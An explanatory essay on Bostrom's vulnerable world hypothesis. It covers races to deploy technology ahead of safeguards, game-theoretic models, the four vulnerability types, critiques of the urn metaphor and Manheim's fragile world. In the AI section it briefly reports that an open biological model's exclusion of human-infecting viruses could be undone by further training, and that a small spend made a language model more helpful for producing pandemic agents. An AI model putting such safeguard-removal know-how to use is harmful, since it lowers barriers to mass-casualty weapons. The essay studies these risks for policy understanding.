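# Vulnerable-world scenarios: when races to deploy powerful technologies outpace safeguards

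## How a dangerous technology can arrive before its safeguards

Vulnerable-world scenarios are possible futures in which a technology can damage civilization as a whole before anyone has an adequate defence against it. The usual examples are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The name comes from Nick Bostrom's philosophical paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which discusses the possibility that continued invention will make such devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become much stronger.

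The basic pattern has three steps:

1. Someone develops a capability that can do great harm.
2. Rivals gain by using it early, so waiting has a price.
3. Adequate protection takes longer to build than the capability did.

All three conditions matter. A dangerous capability can stay in the laboratory until protection is ready if nobody gains by rushing to deploy it, and rushing does little damage if protection is quick to build.

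Nuclear weapons fit the pattern fairly well. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb, justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would build one first. The United States used the bomb in 1945, as soon as it was ready, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. Bostrom recounts that nuclear strategists generally date "strategic stability" to the mid-1960s, when both sides had forces that could survive a surprise attack and strike back. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Deterrence is also only a partial safeguard, because it gives a government a reason not to launch a missile but can't stop one already in the air.

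A *safeguard* here means any technical, legal or institutional measure that prevents or limits a technology's harm. The *period of vulnerability* is the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the arrival of adequate protection against it. Bostrom points out that this period never ends if no protective technology is possible and people do not lose the dangerous one. The worst possible outcome of this period is an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as an irreversible collapse.

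AI safeguards can arrive late partly because institutions move slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, observes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Evidence about new risks also emerges slowly, so governments must choose between acting early, which may entrench rules that don't work, and waiting for firm evidence, which may leave the public exposed. Safeguards could therefore lag even if AI developers had no rivals, but rivalry makes the lag more dangerous because it gives developers a reason not to wait.

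A *race* is a competition in which the rewards for being first or ahead are large enough to tempt actors to spend less on safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-round survey of 272 experts, similarly describes AI races as developers or states rapidly building and deploying systems for strategic or economic advantage, which raises the risk of releasing unsafe ones. Competition does not always have this effect. The reason it sometimes does is easiest to see in a case without advanced technology.

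### Hockey helmets

In 1969 Teddy Green, an ice hockey player for the Boston Bruins, suffered a brain injury from an opponent's stick. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), draws on the press coverage. Players gave several reasons for not wearing helmets: vanity, fear of ridicule, and an honest belief that a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage. One said that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league forced everyone to. Green's teammate Don Awrey, shaken by the injury, announced that he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Boston television viewers knew that he didn't.

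If a helmet makes a hockey player slightly less effective, a player who takes his off gains a small edge and puts his opponents at a disadvantage. Economists call this disadvantage a *negative externality*, a harm that one actor's choice imposes on others and that the actor does not have to take into account. Once every player has taken his helmet off, the edges cancel out and only the head injuries remain. This is a *collective action problem*, in which each person does what is best for himself, given what the others are doing, and everyone ends up worse off than if all had acted differently. A compulsory rule then appeals to the people it restrains. According to a Taipei Times (2005) column, hockey players left to choose for themselves skate without helmets, but in secret ballots they almost always favour a rule requiring them.

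The right policy depends partly on whether hockey players go without helmets to avoid ridicule or to gain an edge. If they only fear looking silly, nobody will want to take his helmet off once everyone has one on, so the rule needs enforcing only until then. If playing bareheaded gives a real advantage, players will always be tempted to cheat, and somebody has to keep enforcing the rule. Both motives were present in hockey. A safety standard for a dangerous technology could likewise be of either kind, and one that each firm would quietly break if it could is much harder to maintain than one that firms happily keep as long as everyone else does.

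Externalities in AI are often less symmetrical than in hockey, because the people harmed may not be competitors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that enables someone to make sexual images of a person without their consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't included in the developer's cost of making the product. A developer that considers only its own costs will therefore invest too little in prevention, even if it has no competitors.

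### A two-player version

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the helmet problem precise. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to test a powerful system thoroughly before releasing it. In each cell below, the first number is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B. The numbers are invented, and only their pattern matters.

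| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A skips testing** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. So A does better by skipping whatever B does, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. Both skip and get 2 each, though both would have preferred the top-left cell, where each gets 3.

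When both developers skip testing, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If A alone went back to testing, it would fall from 2 to 1. This outcome is stable even though both developers would be better off if both tested. Testing by both is *not* an equilibrium, because either developer could move from 3 to 4 by skipping.

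This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling explains what drives it by comparing how a player's choice affects that player with how it affects the other. Here, skipping always raises the skipper's payoff by 1 and lowers the rival's by 2, so the externality is opposite to the private gain and larger. When both players skip, each gains 1 from its own choice and loses 2 from the other's, for a net loss of 1.

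With the same payoffs, if a regulator fines any developer that skips testing and the fine is worth more than 1, testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Both developers then test, both get 3, and neither pays the fine. Two purely self-interested developers would vote for this regulator, just as the hockey players voted for helmets. Legislatures, agencies and courts can play this role within a country, but *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) stresses that no overarching authority can do so between countries.

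With more than two players, a partial agreement may be worth having. Schelling defines *k* as the size of the smallest group whose members would gain by showing restraint together even if nobody else joined. Suppose there are ten developers, and each one that tests loses 1 and gives every other developer a benefit of 0.25. Five testers only break even, since each receives 4 × 0.25 and loses 1. Six testers each come out 0.25 ahead, so *k* is 6. The four developers that don't test each receive 1.5 and lose nothing. In some situations no such group exists. Schelling gives the example of whaling, where no number of restrained whalers can make themselves better off by holding back if enough other boats hunt without limit.

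This conclusion depends on the assumed numbers, which could be wrong. If skipping tests led to a public failure that cost the developer 2 in lost customers, testing would be the better choice even without a regulator. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* makes roughly this point, saying that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American reactor accident, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. It is unclear whether the law would add to the developer's loss. Bengio and colleagues note that victims may struggle to trace a harm to any particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders and users.

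More elaborate models also give mixed answers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition among the downstream firms generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The upstream provider may invest too little, because the other firms do not fully compensate it for the benefits they get from its safety work. The claim that competition erodes safety is therefore too simple. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that reasonable individual decisions can add up to a less safe arrangement, but that this has to be shown for the particular setting. There is less evidence from actual behaviour than there is theory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*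 (2026), which put human participants into a simplified race, describes direct empirical evidence as still limited.

### Misuse, accident and competition

Discussions of dangerous technology often conflate three sources of harm. *Misuse* is deliberate, as when someone commits fraud with a fake voice recording or releases a pathogen. In an *accident*, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that these two categories leave out a great deal because they focus on the last link in the causal chain, the malicious user or the faulty machine. Their third category, *structural*, covers the incentives that led people to take the risk. The most important of these here is competition that makes a known risk worth taking for each actor.

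One example is the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The crash was an accident, but most of the explanation lies in the decision to disable the brake and the pressures behind it.

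In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that careful calculation had instead left a 1 per cent chance of ending all life on Earth, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and they might have decided that the test was worth the risk. If the atmosphere had then ignited, nobody would have intended it, but it would hardly have been ordinary bad luck. Bostrom classifies such a disaster as a coordination failure if the same actors would have waited had they been able to coordinate, and as a misjudgement or plain misfortune if they would still have gone ahead.

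The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Restricting access and punishing offenders can reduce misuse, and more careful engineering can reduce accidents. Neither does much about competition, because an actor that becomes more careful on its own may lose its place to a less careful one, leaving the overall risk about the same. Changing everyone's incentives at once does help with competition, as the fine does in the two-developer game. Real events often mix the categories. Better engineers might well have helped at Uber, but they would have faced the same pressure to switch off the brake.

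### Forecasts, models and scenarios

Claims about catastrophes that have not happened come in different forms, and a reader can go badly wrong by taking one for another.

A *forecast* attaches a probability to an event, usually by some date. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 per cent, and skilled generalists gave 8 per cent. A forecast's great merit is that people can check it afterwards and, over many forecasts, learn whose probabilities to trust. That merit mostly disappears for existential catastrophe, because there are no past cases to learn from and there would be no one to check the forecast if it happened. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a guide for officials from the UK Government Office for Science,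 explains that forecasts that extend past trends are also weaker over long periods, because they rely on a fixed view of how the overall system works and become less reliable as the world changes.

A *model* of a race is a set of assumptions together with what follows from them. The payoff table above is a very small one. Given its numbers, it follows with certainty that both developers skip testing, but whether any real pair of companies faces those payoffs is an empirical question. A model can show which assumption its result depends on. In the table, the result depends on whether a developer that skips testing bears a private cost greater than 1, so an investigator would at least know to measure that cost.

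A *scenario* is a coherent account of a possible future, which planners use to test their plans. Alongside the forecasts, Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI in 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They were developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's analysis treats all four as plausible and does not rank them by likelihood. An official can test a proposed law against each one. If the law fails badly in one, the official has learned something about the law, but not about how likely that future is. Each detail that makes a scenario more vivid also makes that exact course of events less probable, because more things have to happen as described.

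### Philosophy, game theory and foresight

Work on existential risk, most of it by philosophers, examines what humanity could lose and what conditions make that loss likely. Besides Bostrom's hypothesis, its best-known framing is Toby Ord's description of the present as a limited period of unusually high existential risk. Game theory adds an explanation of why people who can see the danger would proceed anyway, and of when they wouldn't. Government foresight uses structured methods to prepare for several possible futures, and so addresses what a state should do without knowing which one will occur.

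The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a future in which AI progress takes off and safety loses priority amid race dynamics, though it does not assess how likely each scenario is. An official who finds that future plausible is assuming something, knowingly or not, about what developers gain or lose by cutting corners. If the harm falls mostly on others, the race can happen without any developer intending harm, but if it falls mostly on the developer that cuts corners, the race needs another explanation.

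## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its four types of vulnerability

A race between developers can cause a dangerous technology to arrive before its safeguards. A single person with no rivals could do as much damage if the technology were destructive enough and easy enough to use. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis covers both dangers, as well as disasters that nobody intends and that involve no race.

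### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn. The balls are possible inventions, including scientific ideas, institutions and ideologies as well as machines. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A *black ball* is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than to especially careful or wise technology policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things.

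Inventions from other societies have helped destroy civilizations before. European ships and weapons, for example, could count as a black ball for many indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. The closest cases to self-destruction have been local. On one account, the Easter Islanders cut down their own forests and then suffered an environmental collapse.

To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom changes one fact in the history of nuclear physics. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion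 by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, a scenario he calls "easy nukes".

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. He could have asked other physicists not to publish, as he did in real life, but few would have agreed without knowing the reason, and explaining it would have spread the secret further. Even if he had then convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, physics students forced out of their field would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. Scientists abroad would have discovered the method independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have been willing to confiscate glass and batteries, but broken glass would have remained scattered everywhere for years.

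In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity under strict surveillance, and police may summarily execute anyone caught with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb. Even then, the danger would return as soon as survivors relearned how to make sheet glass and electric generators.

This story differs from real history only in a fact about physics, which was favourable by luck. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. The main obstacle to making nuclear weapons is getting the fissile material, not the cost of the energy.

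### The wording of the hypothesis

In its loose form, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point have capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has gone far enough in leaving the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This is his name for a world order, including the present one, with three features:

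1. **Limited preventive policing.** States can't monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even by doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are involved.
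3. **Diverse motivations.** There are many actors, with the wide range of motives found among humans. Many of them act largely from self-interest, and a few, the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Anarchy" here includes states' imperfect control over their own citizens as well as the absence of a world government. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders, and Bostrom worries about what the same failure rate would mean if individuals had far more destructive tools.

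*Civilizational devastation* means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. In a world of 8 billion people, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression fell well short of the economic threshold, since it shrank the world economy by an estimated 15 per cent at most, and output had largely returned a few years later.

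This threshold is much lower than existential catastrophe, because humanity could recover. Bostrom sets it there to identify when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures. Someone who distrusts government surveillance might still accept much more of it to stop whole regions from being destroyed every so often. Bostrom also defines a stricter version of the hypothesis, the x-VWH, in which the default outcome is existential catastrophe. An argument for the ordinary hypothesis doesn't necessarily support the stricter one, because an invention that would kill 2 billion people might leave the rest able to rebuild.

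Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it's false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed. A vulnerability can close, as it would in "easy nukes" if a later invention made it affordable to keep the explosions from doing unacceptable damage. The world could also leave the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom's main proposals for doing so are much stronger policing and global governance, which have serious drawbacks.

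### Type-1: easy nukes

A *Type-1 vulnerability* exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes civilizational devastation extremely likely. A technology that does more damage per use can qualify even if it is harder to use.

Bostrom illustrates this with two scenarios. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. This might not be a Type-1 vulnerability, because most cities would plausibly survive, though a well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five such people working for a year can make a biological agent that kills billions after one release. This is a Type-1 vulnerability, because only one team anywhere has to succeed, and Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed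 within a few years. Such teams are plausible, since both Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

He also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each of them killed 150,000 others, 1.2 billion people would die, which is the threshold for devastation. In "easy nukes", they could do this without coordinating or even knowing of one another, whereas a single conspiracy would find it very hard to plant hundreds of bombs in hundreds of cities.

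The figure of 8,000 is very rough. It relies on Bostrom's judgement, not a measured rate, that one person in a million would want to do this, and many of those people would be too disorganized to manage it. If only one in a hundred succeeded, there would be 80 attacks, and each would have to kill 15 million people to reach the threshold. A small bomb probably couldn't kill that many, but a single successful attack with the pathogen would be enough to reach the threshold.

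By the same arithmetic, reducing the number of such people would help less than one might expect. Suppose that a given black ball devastates civilization once a certain number of people use it, and that this number is between 1 and 8,000, with each tenfold range equally likely (10 to 100 is as likely as 100 to 1,000). Halving the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 prevents disaster only if the number needed is above 4,000, which has a probability of log 2 / log 8,000, or about 8 per cent. Bostrom reasons in the same way and suggests a reduction in risk of 5 or 10 per cent.

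### Type-2a: safe first strike

In a *Type-2a vulnerability*, mass destruction might still be difficult, but powerful actors can cause civilization-devastating harm and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, have incentives to do so.

Bostrom's example is a less stable Cold War. The real one became more stable in the mid-1960s partly because each side believed that nobody could find all of its missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track, each nuclear blast had destroyed other warheads over a much wider area, and missile launches had been very hard to detect, the side that struck first would have survived fairly well, or at least believed it would, and the other side would have been destroyed. A government that didn't want a war might then have attacked because it feared that its rival, in the same position, was about to attack first.

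People disagree about how close the real Cold War came to this. President Kennedy later put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability was always very low. The submarines may also have been less safe than people thought. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a period when the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

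The prospect of economic gain, as well as fear, could create a Type-2a vulnerability. Some scholars think conquest has become less common because it is no longer very profitable. A technology that made land or raw materials much more valuable could make it profitable again.

Type-1 and Type-2a vulnerabilities differ in whose motives matter. In "easy nukes", a Type-1 scenario, ordinary people are no threat, but so many people have the capability that the rare exceptions are enough to cause catastrophe. In Type-2a scenarios, only a handful of leaders have the capability, which wouldn't be very alarming if only one leader in a million would launch a first strike. It becomes alarming when ordinary leaders, with ordinary concern for their countries' safety, would launch one.

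### Type-2b: worse global warming

In a *Type-2b vulnerability*, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is civilizational devastation.

Bostrom illustrates this by supposing that the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that the world faced warming of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. Fossil fuels might also have been cheaper and clean energy harder to develop. He admits that this scenario is somewhat far-fetched, because the air once contained so much carbon dioxide that complex life might never have evolved on such a planet. A more realistic version would involve an artificial gas. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer, are also powerful greenhouse gases. Industry could have used them on a far greater scale, with dramatic effects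 on the climate that only appeared later.

Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. On an income of $20,000, that would be under $200 a year. His evidence is that most people give little to global charity. This isn't conclusive because, as he notes, people may be willing to give up more to avoid causing a harm than to do an equal amount of good.

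Billions of people here face the same problem as the hockey players, and a compulsory rule could again leave everyone better off. But many countries would have to adopt the rule, and each would do better by staying out while the others complied.

### Type-0: surprising strangelets

A *Type-0 vulnerability* is a technology with a hidden risk, so that discovering it leads by default to accidental devastation. The zero refers to the number of ill-intentioned actors required.

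Bostrom's example is a high-energy physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this risk and found it negligible. If the disaster did happen, extreme bad luck could be the cause, but Bostrom thinks a mistake in the analysis would be far more likely.

American scientists made a mistake of this kind in 1954. Before Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb test in the Pacific, they calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that only one isotope of lithium in the bomb, lithium-6, would contribute to the reaction. The other, lithium-7, contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Nielsen (2026) writes in *Which Future?* that the unexpected fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation.

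Physicists had also checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. In their 1946 report, they found it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In a hypothetical scenario Bostrom calls "Castle Bravissimo", the atmosphere is ignitable, physicists miss this through an error as easy to make as the one about lithium-7, and the first nuclear test in 1945 ends all life on Earth.

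Type-0 doesn't fit neatly into the hypothesis as Bostrom words it. The hypothesis exempts worlds that leave the semi-anarchic default condition, but neither better policing nor an effective world government would stop an experiment that everyone mistakenly believes is safe, though more caution might.

### Why a deployment race is Type-2a

Bostrom thinks that one version of "Castle Bravissimo" is a Type-2a vulnerability, although the scenario looks like a plain accident. In that version, calculations leave a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and the Americans fear that Hitler won't wait the ten years needed to settle the question.

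Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the Americans think Germany has a 50 per cent chance of testing its own bomb within the ten years. If the Americans wait, the risk of ignition falls only from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, because the Germans may run the same test, and there is a 50 per cent chance that Hitler gets the bomb first. They could easily decide not to wait. If both sides could reliably commit to waiting, the risk of ignition over those ten years would fall to zero and neither would have to fear the other's bomb. The same leaders, with the same values and the same physics, might therefore test in the first situation and wait in the second.

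That makes the disaster a coordination failure, whereas Bostrom reserves Type-0 for disasters that well-coordinated actors would also have caused. Here powerful actors have an incentive to impose a 1 per cent risk of death on everyone else, which he counts as a civilization-devastating harm.

A country may take such a risk to beat a rival that isn't actually racing. According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed the possibility of a runaway reaction with Hitler, and this may have made Hitler less keen on the bomb. If the Americans had overestimated the German project, they would have taken the same risk for a smaller benefit than they thought.

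Bostrom applies this reasoning to AI in a note. In a race to build machine superintelligence, the leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. The Manhattan Project faced the same choice. Such a deployment race is therefore a Type-2a vulnerability if the harm it risks is large enough. The typology doesn't cover how much risk the leader would accept, which formal race models address.

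### Three dangers from AI

The same four types help to separate dangers that often go under the single name of "AI risk".

*Misuse of a widely available model* would be Type-1 if the model made mass destruction easy enough. Nielsen gives the example of Evo 2, a biological model trained on genetic sequences from roughly 128,000 genomes. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms out of the training data, and the model does very badly when asked to generate a human-infecting virus. But they released the model openly, so anyone with the right data can train it further. Nielsen thinks such training would almost certainly undo the protection quickly. He also reports that a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt made an open language model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents by spending only a few hundred dollars on further training.

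These examples show that safeguards on openly released models are weak, but not that a Type-1 vulnerability already exists, because a person with a helpful model still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. Whether one exists depends on how many people could complete every step and how many others one success would kill. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the main danger of superintelligence is its power and the way it would lower barriers like these, so the danger would remain even if no AI system ever escaped human control.

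A race between two states would be Type-2a if each would have delayed a dangerous system had it been sure the other would too. If both governments mistakenly thought the system was safe, and would have deployed it even under a treaty, the disaster would be Type-0. It could be very hard to tell the two apart afterwards, because the difference lies in what the governments would have done in a situation that never arose. AI could also create a Type-2a vulnerability much more like the original example, since Bostrom lists it, along with swarms of killer drones, among the technologies that might one day give an advantage to whoever attacks first.

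*Gradual harm from many users* has the structure of Type-2b. Nielsen mentions misinformation that pollutes public debate, and compares a possible tax on such harms to a carbon tax. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, imagines far more powerful successors to deepfakes distorting discussion worldwide. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because each user or company might just find the technology convenient or profitable. But neither writer shows how misinformation would reach the hypothesis's threshold of killing 15 per cent of humanity or halving world GDP for a decade. Until someone does, it's an ordinary externality, though possibly a serious one.

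### Is there a black ball in the urn?

The urn makes it tempting to conclude that disaster is only a matter of time. Suppose that every invention has the same chance *p* of being a black ball, and that the draws are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of surviving one draw is 1 − *p*, so the chance of surviving *n* draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one black ball is therefore

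1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in a thousand, this comes to about 63 per cent after 1,000 draws and more than 99 per cent after 5,000. However small *p* is, the result approaches 100 per cent as the draws continue. Bostrom reasons similarly about people who know a dangerous secret. If each has some independent chance of publishing it, and enough people know it, somebody almost certainly will.

The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show whether *p* is above zero, and it applies only if *p* stays constant. If the risk were instead 10 per cent on the first draw and halved with each later draw, perhaps because civilization kept getting better at protecting itself, the chance of ever drawing a black ball would be only about 19 per cent, even if people went on inventing forever.

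*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a contest essay critical of Bostrom's argument, suggests on the basis of history that *p*, the chance that a given ball is black, is at most about one in 500 million. At that rate, a million more inventions would carry a total risk of only 0.2 per cent. But this figure depends on what counts as an invention, and it assumes that future inventions will resemble past ones, which is doubtful if they give people much more power over nature.

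A related argument is that if there were an easy way to destroy the world, it would already have happened by chance. But Nielsen points out that there are so many possible arrangements of matter that only a minute fraction have arisen by chance, even over billions of years. People use their understanding to go straight to the interesting arrangements instead of searching at random, so they could find in decades something that would never have arisen by chance.

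He illustrates this with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire is practically unknown there because carbon dioxide is good at putting fires out. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release oxygen, so a small amount of oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they had learned a lot of chemistry, and by then any of them could start such a fire.

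The assumption that each technology's danger is independent of the others is harder to defend. A new vaccine changes how dangerous an engineered virus is, and Bostrom allows for this when he describes vulnerabilities as closing. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes much further, arguing that if every black ball has a white one that acts as its antidote, faster invention could make the world safer because the antidotes would arrive sooner. If an urn holds only one black ball and its antidote, people who draw one ball at a time get the black one first half the time, but people who draw both at once never face it without the antidote.

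A reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* commented that discovering a protective technology isn't the same as deploying it. An attacker may have to succeed only once in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere, all the time. The essay's author replied that something should count as an antidote only if it's cheap and powerful enough to counter the black ball when both appear together. This rescues the argument only by definition, and leaves open whether such antidotes exist for the technologies that worry Bostrom. The essay mostly assumes that they do.

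Ćirković makes a more basic objection, that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random and so largely overlooks the possibility of understanding and controlling how it happens. All three features of the semi-anarchic default condition concern what happens after a dangerous invention exists. Ćirković thinks that the way humanity chooses what to invent is itself semi-anarchic, and that it makes more sense to fix this than to wait for black balls and then police them. He proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He argues that sceptics who think such a map impossibly complicated bear the burden of proof.

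That last reply isn't very persuasive, since experts' past failures to predict inventions are also a reason to doubt that anyone could draw the map. The map could also be dangerous. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself increase risk by producing information that helps people do harm, and a good map of black balls would give the apocalyptic residual a list of things to try. Still, Ćirković is right that an urn is a crude model of how people invent things. It also lends itself to circular arguments, because anyone who assumes that the urn contains a black ball and that people will keep drawing until it's empty has already assumed that they will draw the black ball.

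Nielsen argues that the number of possible designs grows so fast that humanity will never come close to inventing every possible technology. The urn may therefore never be empty, and it could hold a black ball that nobody ever draws. A ball's colour also isn't always fixed in advance. For example, whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it meets.

Bostrom anticipates some of this and amends the metaphor himself:

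- The balls could have different textures that give a clue to their colour. People could then avoid some of the dangerous ones, which is what *differential technological development* (slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones) requires.
- Elastic bands could connect some of the balls, so that drawing one pulls others along with it.
- The urn is probably shaped like a tube, because some technologies can't come before others. No society is likely to have jet planes and flint axes.
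- Instead of one careful hand, a crowd of prospectors is reaching in for gold, glory and citations.

The simple formula no longer applies if the balls in the urn have textures that hint at their color and elastic bands that link some of them together. But having many prospectors increases the danger, because one who notices a suspicious texture can't stop the others from pulling.

So the argument from repeated draws doesn't prove that a black ball is coming, but Bostrom didn't set out to prove that. His more modest claim, that nobody should be confident the urn is safe, is better supported by the "easy nukes" thought experiment. Before the physics was known, Szilard could not have ruled out a bomb made of glass and metal, and we are in a similar position with discoveries nobody has made yet. This is a reason not to dismiss the danger, but it doesn't establish how likely the danger is.

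Nielsen therefore thinks the right question is how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but not human extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, but only they could afford to. He believes that by 2026 bioengineering had put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors, for much less money. His earlier notes describe an opposite extreme to the vulnerable world hypothesis, with many possibilities in between. This "Friendly World Hypothesis" holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition.

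### The fragile world

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim adds a fifth possibility to Bostrom's four. He argues that white and grey balls could bring down civilization as they accumulate, even if the urn contains no black balls.

Manheim replaces the urn with a robot exploring a landscape for rewards. The robot faces an *explore–exploit* problem, the machine-learning term for a choice between looking for something better and using what one has already found. It will miss most of the rewards if it never explores, but if it explores recklessly it may fall into a trap, the equivalent of a black ball. The robot's digging also changes the landscape, and even if there are no traps, it can undermine the ground until one more step causes a collapse.

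The digging stands for growing dependence. A traditional family farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could borrow from the neighbours if something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialized computer chips and software running on distant servers. If the servers fail, the farmer may be unable to run the irrigation system. If a system needs all of its *N* parts, and part *i* fails independently with probability *Fᵢ*, then the probability that the whole system fails is

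1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ), where *n* = *N*.

This is the black-ball formula, except that each draw has its own probability. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, a system with 20 parts has an 18 per cent chance of failing that year, and a system with 200 parts has an 87 per cent chance.

A system can break without civilization collapsing, since many systems have backups and engineers repair most failures. Manheim acknowledges this and sets further conditions for a global collapse. People must be unable to return to simpler alternatives, failures must be rare enough that very complex systems get built before anything goes wrong, and one failure must either trigger others or come from a shared weak point. Car makers discovered such a weak point after the 2011 tsunami in Japan. They had tried to protect their supply chains, but all their suppliers of metallic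 paint bought pigment from the same factory.

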